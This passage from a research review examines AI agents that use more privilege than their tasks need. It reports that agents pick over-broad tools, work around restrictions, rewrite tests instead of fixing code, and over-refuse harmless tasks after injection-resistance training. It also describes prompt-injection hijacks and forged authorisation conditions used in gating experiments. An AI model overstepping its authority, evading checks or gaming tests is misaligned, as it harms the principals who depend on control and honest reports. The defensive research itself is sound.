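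The missing number determines whether to permit the broad tool at all. Suppose 5% of tasks really need it, and it is worth $20 on each of those, or $1 per task on average. On the other 95%, the agent uses it at the rate in the table. Permitting it is then worthwhile with Claude Sonnet 4.6 if a needless use costs less than about $41. The limit is $11 with GPT-5.2 and $1.62 with Qwen3-8B. (With fewer errors than in the test, all three limits would probably be higher.)

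Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse in *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on 600 requests about email, online shopping and files. For each request, a model had to choose one of 20 "skills", which are written instructions for a type of job. The right answer was the least privileged skill that could do the job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 40.3% of requests, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed on 35.5%. In nearly all the failures, the model chose a broader skill than necessary.

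The difference may arise because broad access was easier to recognise in ToolPrivBench, where one tool was called "admin force entry". In FORTIS, narrow and broad skills overlap, and the broad ones are often more convenient because they need fewer details, such as a folder name. In a second part of FORTIS, models chose tools to carry out a given skill, and 44% to 61% of their selections counted as over-privileged. Those figures are probably too high, because the definition includes any tool outside the reference answer, even one with no more privilege.

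### Prompting and training

The simplest way to reduce unnecessary use of higher-privilege tools is to instruct the agent to avoid it. Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry before escalating. This reduced unnecessary use, but the effect weakened once the lower-privilege tools began to fail.

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce needless use of privilege. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests lowered its score on a measure of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7, but raised the share of ToolPrivBench scenarios in which it used needless privilege from 50.4% to 60.7%. The same training lowered that share only from 68.8% to 62.5% in another small model. A request to enrol a student isn't harmful, so learning to refuse harmful requests gives a model no particular reason to avoid using an administrator's tool for the task.

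Yang and colleagues then trained models to show restraint. The models first imitated examples of good choices, then practised on new scenarios. A model earned 1 point for finishing with lower-privilege tools and 0.3 points for escalating after trying all of those, and lost 1 point for escalating too soon. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. In the theory's terms, the training brings v closer to u without changing D. But the training scenarios had the same design as the test, so it is unclear whether the restraint carries over to other settings.

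*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 tasks that involved running commands and calling tools. Each task had limits on six scales of authority, such as changing data or reading secrets, set at the most the task should require. The model lost reward for exceeding them. In 2,896 attempts at 500 new tasks, the model exceeded its authority 0.79% of the time, compared with 4.56% before training. The share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority or other violations rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. These results come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the other two runs reached only about 86%, compared with 97.6% for the best.

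On ToolPrivBench, the training made almost no difference until the prompt also asked for restraint:

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| After 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench | 38.1% | 26.7% |

A principal therefore can't assume that an agent trained to avoid needless privilege with one set of tools will avoid it with another. Even in the table's best case, the agent used needless privilege more than a quarter of the time.

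### Hiding risky tools until they are authorised

Prompts and training affect which action an agent picks from the set of actions D. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a method that changes D itself at every step. The method shows the agent only the tools needed next and hides risky ones until certain facts are established. Software outside the model must refuse calls to hidden tools, so that hiding a tool also withdraws permission to use it.

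Each tool has an entry recording what the agent must know before using it, what it produces and how risky it is. Reading is low risk, a reversible change is medium, and sending, deleting or paying is high. A medium- or high-risk tool also has authorisation conditions, such as "recipient confirmed". At each step, the software does the following:

1. It looks for sequences of tools that lead from what the agent knows to the goal, and chooses the one with the lowest score.
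2. It takes the tools in that sequence that the agent could use now.
3. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorisation conditions are not met.
4. If no tool is left, it offers the least risky trusted tool that can establish a missing condition. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for outside help.

The score of a sequence is

score = Σ cost + λ × Σ risk

where each tool costs 1, and the risk is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. Suppose the agent can reach a goal with one high-risk tool or with four low-risk ones. The scores are 1 + 4λ and 4. At λ = 0.5 the risky route has the lower score, 3 against 4. At λ = 1 it has the higher one, 5 against 4.

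An agent answering an email about a budget first sees a search tool, then tools for reading and drafting. It gets the sending tool only after the recipient is confirmed. If the task is only to summarise the email, the agent never gets the sending tool, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make the agent use it.

Iyer and Babu's results show no tradeoff between safety and success, although they present λ as a way to trade one against the other. The agent never saw an unauthorised risky tool at any value of λ. It finished 89% of the 182 tasks when λ was 0.5 or less, and all of them when λ was 1 or more. The other tasks failed at low values because the software chose a risky shortcut, which step 3 blocked. The hard limit in step 3 provided all the safety, while the penalty helped the software find routes that the limit allowed. In a larger system, a much higher λ could still send an agent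 on very long detours.

To test the method against hijacking, Iyer and Babu used a simple program that obeys any injected instruction if it can see the necessary tool:

| Tools the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 or so | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool it could use now | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tools on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
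| The next authorised tools, with λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

They repeated the last two tests with seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Every model made the dangerous call in 25% of trials without the authorisation check and in none with it. Each also completed all the tasks that required an authorised risky action. The identical results suggest that the models had little choice. The software forced models to call a tool where possible, and in a quarter of the tasks the dangerous tool was probably one of very few available. The trials confirm that an agent can't call a tool the software withholds, but they show little about how well these models resist attacks.

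The guarantee holds only if an attacker's text can't establish an authorisation condition. When Iyer and Babu let the injected text forge one, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%. The conditions also have to be meaningful. In the benchmark, the tool that reads a file also establishes approval to delete it, but most principals would want a person to give that approval.

In the hijacking formula, this method raises the lowest u in D during steps when the agent may be reading an attacker's text. The experiment doesn't measure the probability of a hijack. It also doesn't measure losses, because the risk values of 0, 1 and 4 only rank the tools.

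### Permissions based on the task

Iyer and Babu's method needs an accurate entry for every tool. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tries to predict D from the user's request before the agent starts. An agent gets a permission only if its department is allowed to hold that permission and a classifier predicts the task needs it. Rules then remove forbidden combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company.

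Noyan used 600 written requests from a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. One classifier was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the requests. The other was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and all 15 together weigh 31. On the remaining 100 requests, with the same confidence thresholds, the results were:

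| Classifier | Tasks denied a permission they needed | Tasks granted a permission they didn't need | Average weight of unneeded permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% | 1.12 |

Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security measure, because a wrongly denied permission gives an attacker nothing. The better choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs, which Noyan does not measure. Suppose a user can fix a wrong denial in a minute, at a cost of 50 cents. Claude Haiku then saves 5 cents per task in denials, while RoBERTa-large reduces the unneeded weight by 0.49, so RoBERTa-large is better if one unit of weight adds more than about 10 cents of expected loss per task. If a wrong denial instead ruins a job worth $20, RoBERTa-large is better only if one unit adds more than about $4.

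Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the total weight, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The weight removed includes permissions the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The remaining weight is more informative. The department limits leave an average of 22.35 per task, and the full system leaves 4.85, of which only about 0.5 is unneeded. (This uses slightly stricter thresholds than the table.) Predicting permissions for each task therefore removes nearly all the unneeded weight, but the full system also denies at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks.

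Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be wrongly denied a permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to be at least 0.90. No version met both. Handling outside email with a fixed list of allowed recipients reduced wrong denials from 21% to 18%.

The rules about combinations added nothing when the classifier was working. If an attacker bypassed the classifier, the rules would reduce the weight of permissions in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but would also block 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent needed only one of the two permissions. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only if the agent tries to use it after using the first, but hasn't tested this.

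The test included only legitimate requests, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle attacks. Someone who can alter a request may be able to make the classifier grant too many permissions. The training and test requests also came from the same six departments, and the classifier might do worse in a new one.

Strict limits make it harder to judge an agent, because a failure may be due to the policy rather than the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore checks whether each task can still be solved under its strictest policy.

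### Training the agent or limiting it from outside

Some researchers think training is the wrong approach altogether. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". Li and Zhao (2026) make the most detailed case in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They argue that a defamatory sentence is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from its words. A command to delete user 7731 is harmful only if the person in charge didn't authorise it, and the command looks the same either way. Li and Zhao conclude that training can't teach a model to stay within its authority, because what the model reads doesn't show what it is authorised to do, and that software outside the model has to keep a record of that authority and check each action against it.

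Li and Zhao's evidence comes mainly from their own earlier papers. In one, models trained to resist prompt injection failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. One trained model also complied with 78% of a set of attacks that presented requests to delete a user's account as tests of the feature. The original model had refused such a request. They infer that the training had taught the model to look for suspicious words, which these requests didn't contain.

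This is good evidence against relying on a model's refusals, and the results from Yang and colleagues on ordinary safety training support the same conclusion. But some training can work. Training that rewards restraint reduced excess authority in both experiments, without making the agents much less capable. A principal can state the agent's authority in the prompt, and the task often implies it. For example, an agent asked to summarise a bug report can infer that it shouldn't delete anything.

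Li and Zhao also say that models hold back in under 1.5% of cases and otherwise err towards more authority. They cite FORTIS for this, where GPT-5.5 gave no usable answer to 14.6% of the requests to choose tools, and GPT-5.4 to 22.8%. Some of these answers may have been in the wrong format.

Outside limits also have weaknesses. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that they depend on somebody having written the right policy. An agent may also misuse a permission it legitimately holds, as when it rewrites a test instead of patching the code. Li and Zhao themselves list specifying authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that enforcement while the agent is running was one of the two main gaps.

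Limits can also leave an agent another way to get the same result. It can often edit a file, for example, instead of running a command that the system would review. Tu and Tu cite a test of Claude Code's automatic approval in which the reviewing model did not check 36.8% of actions. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

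Tu and Tu recommend using both methods, and the theory suggests why. Training mainly improves what the agent picks from D when nobody has hijacked it. Outside limits remove actions from D, which also protects the principal when someone has. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 4.56% of tasks before training and 0.79% after, at an average cost of $50. A hijack happens once in 1,000 tasks and costs $2,000. Outside limits prevent 80% of both losses, and training has no effect on hijacks. Apart from the two rates, which come from Tu and Tu, the numbers are invented. The expected loss per task is:

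| | No outside limits | Outside limits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | $4.28 | $0.86 |
| Training | $2.40 | $0.48 |

Outside limits and training each reduce losses, and using both reduces them most. Outside limits have the larger effect here because they also reduce losses from hijacking. Training still removes almost half of the remaining loss, because some of the permissions the agent needs also allow harmful actions.

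The table leaves out the cost of wrong denials. Once the agent has had the training, outside limits save another $1.92 per task. Suppose they deny a needed permission in 21% of tasks, as RoBERTa-large did, and each denial costs 50 cents. Wrong denials then cost the principal about 10 cents per task, so the principal should keep the limits. If each denial costs more than about $9, the principal would do better with looser limits or none.
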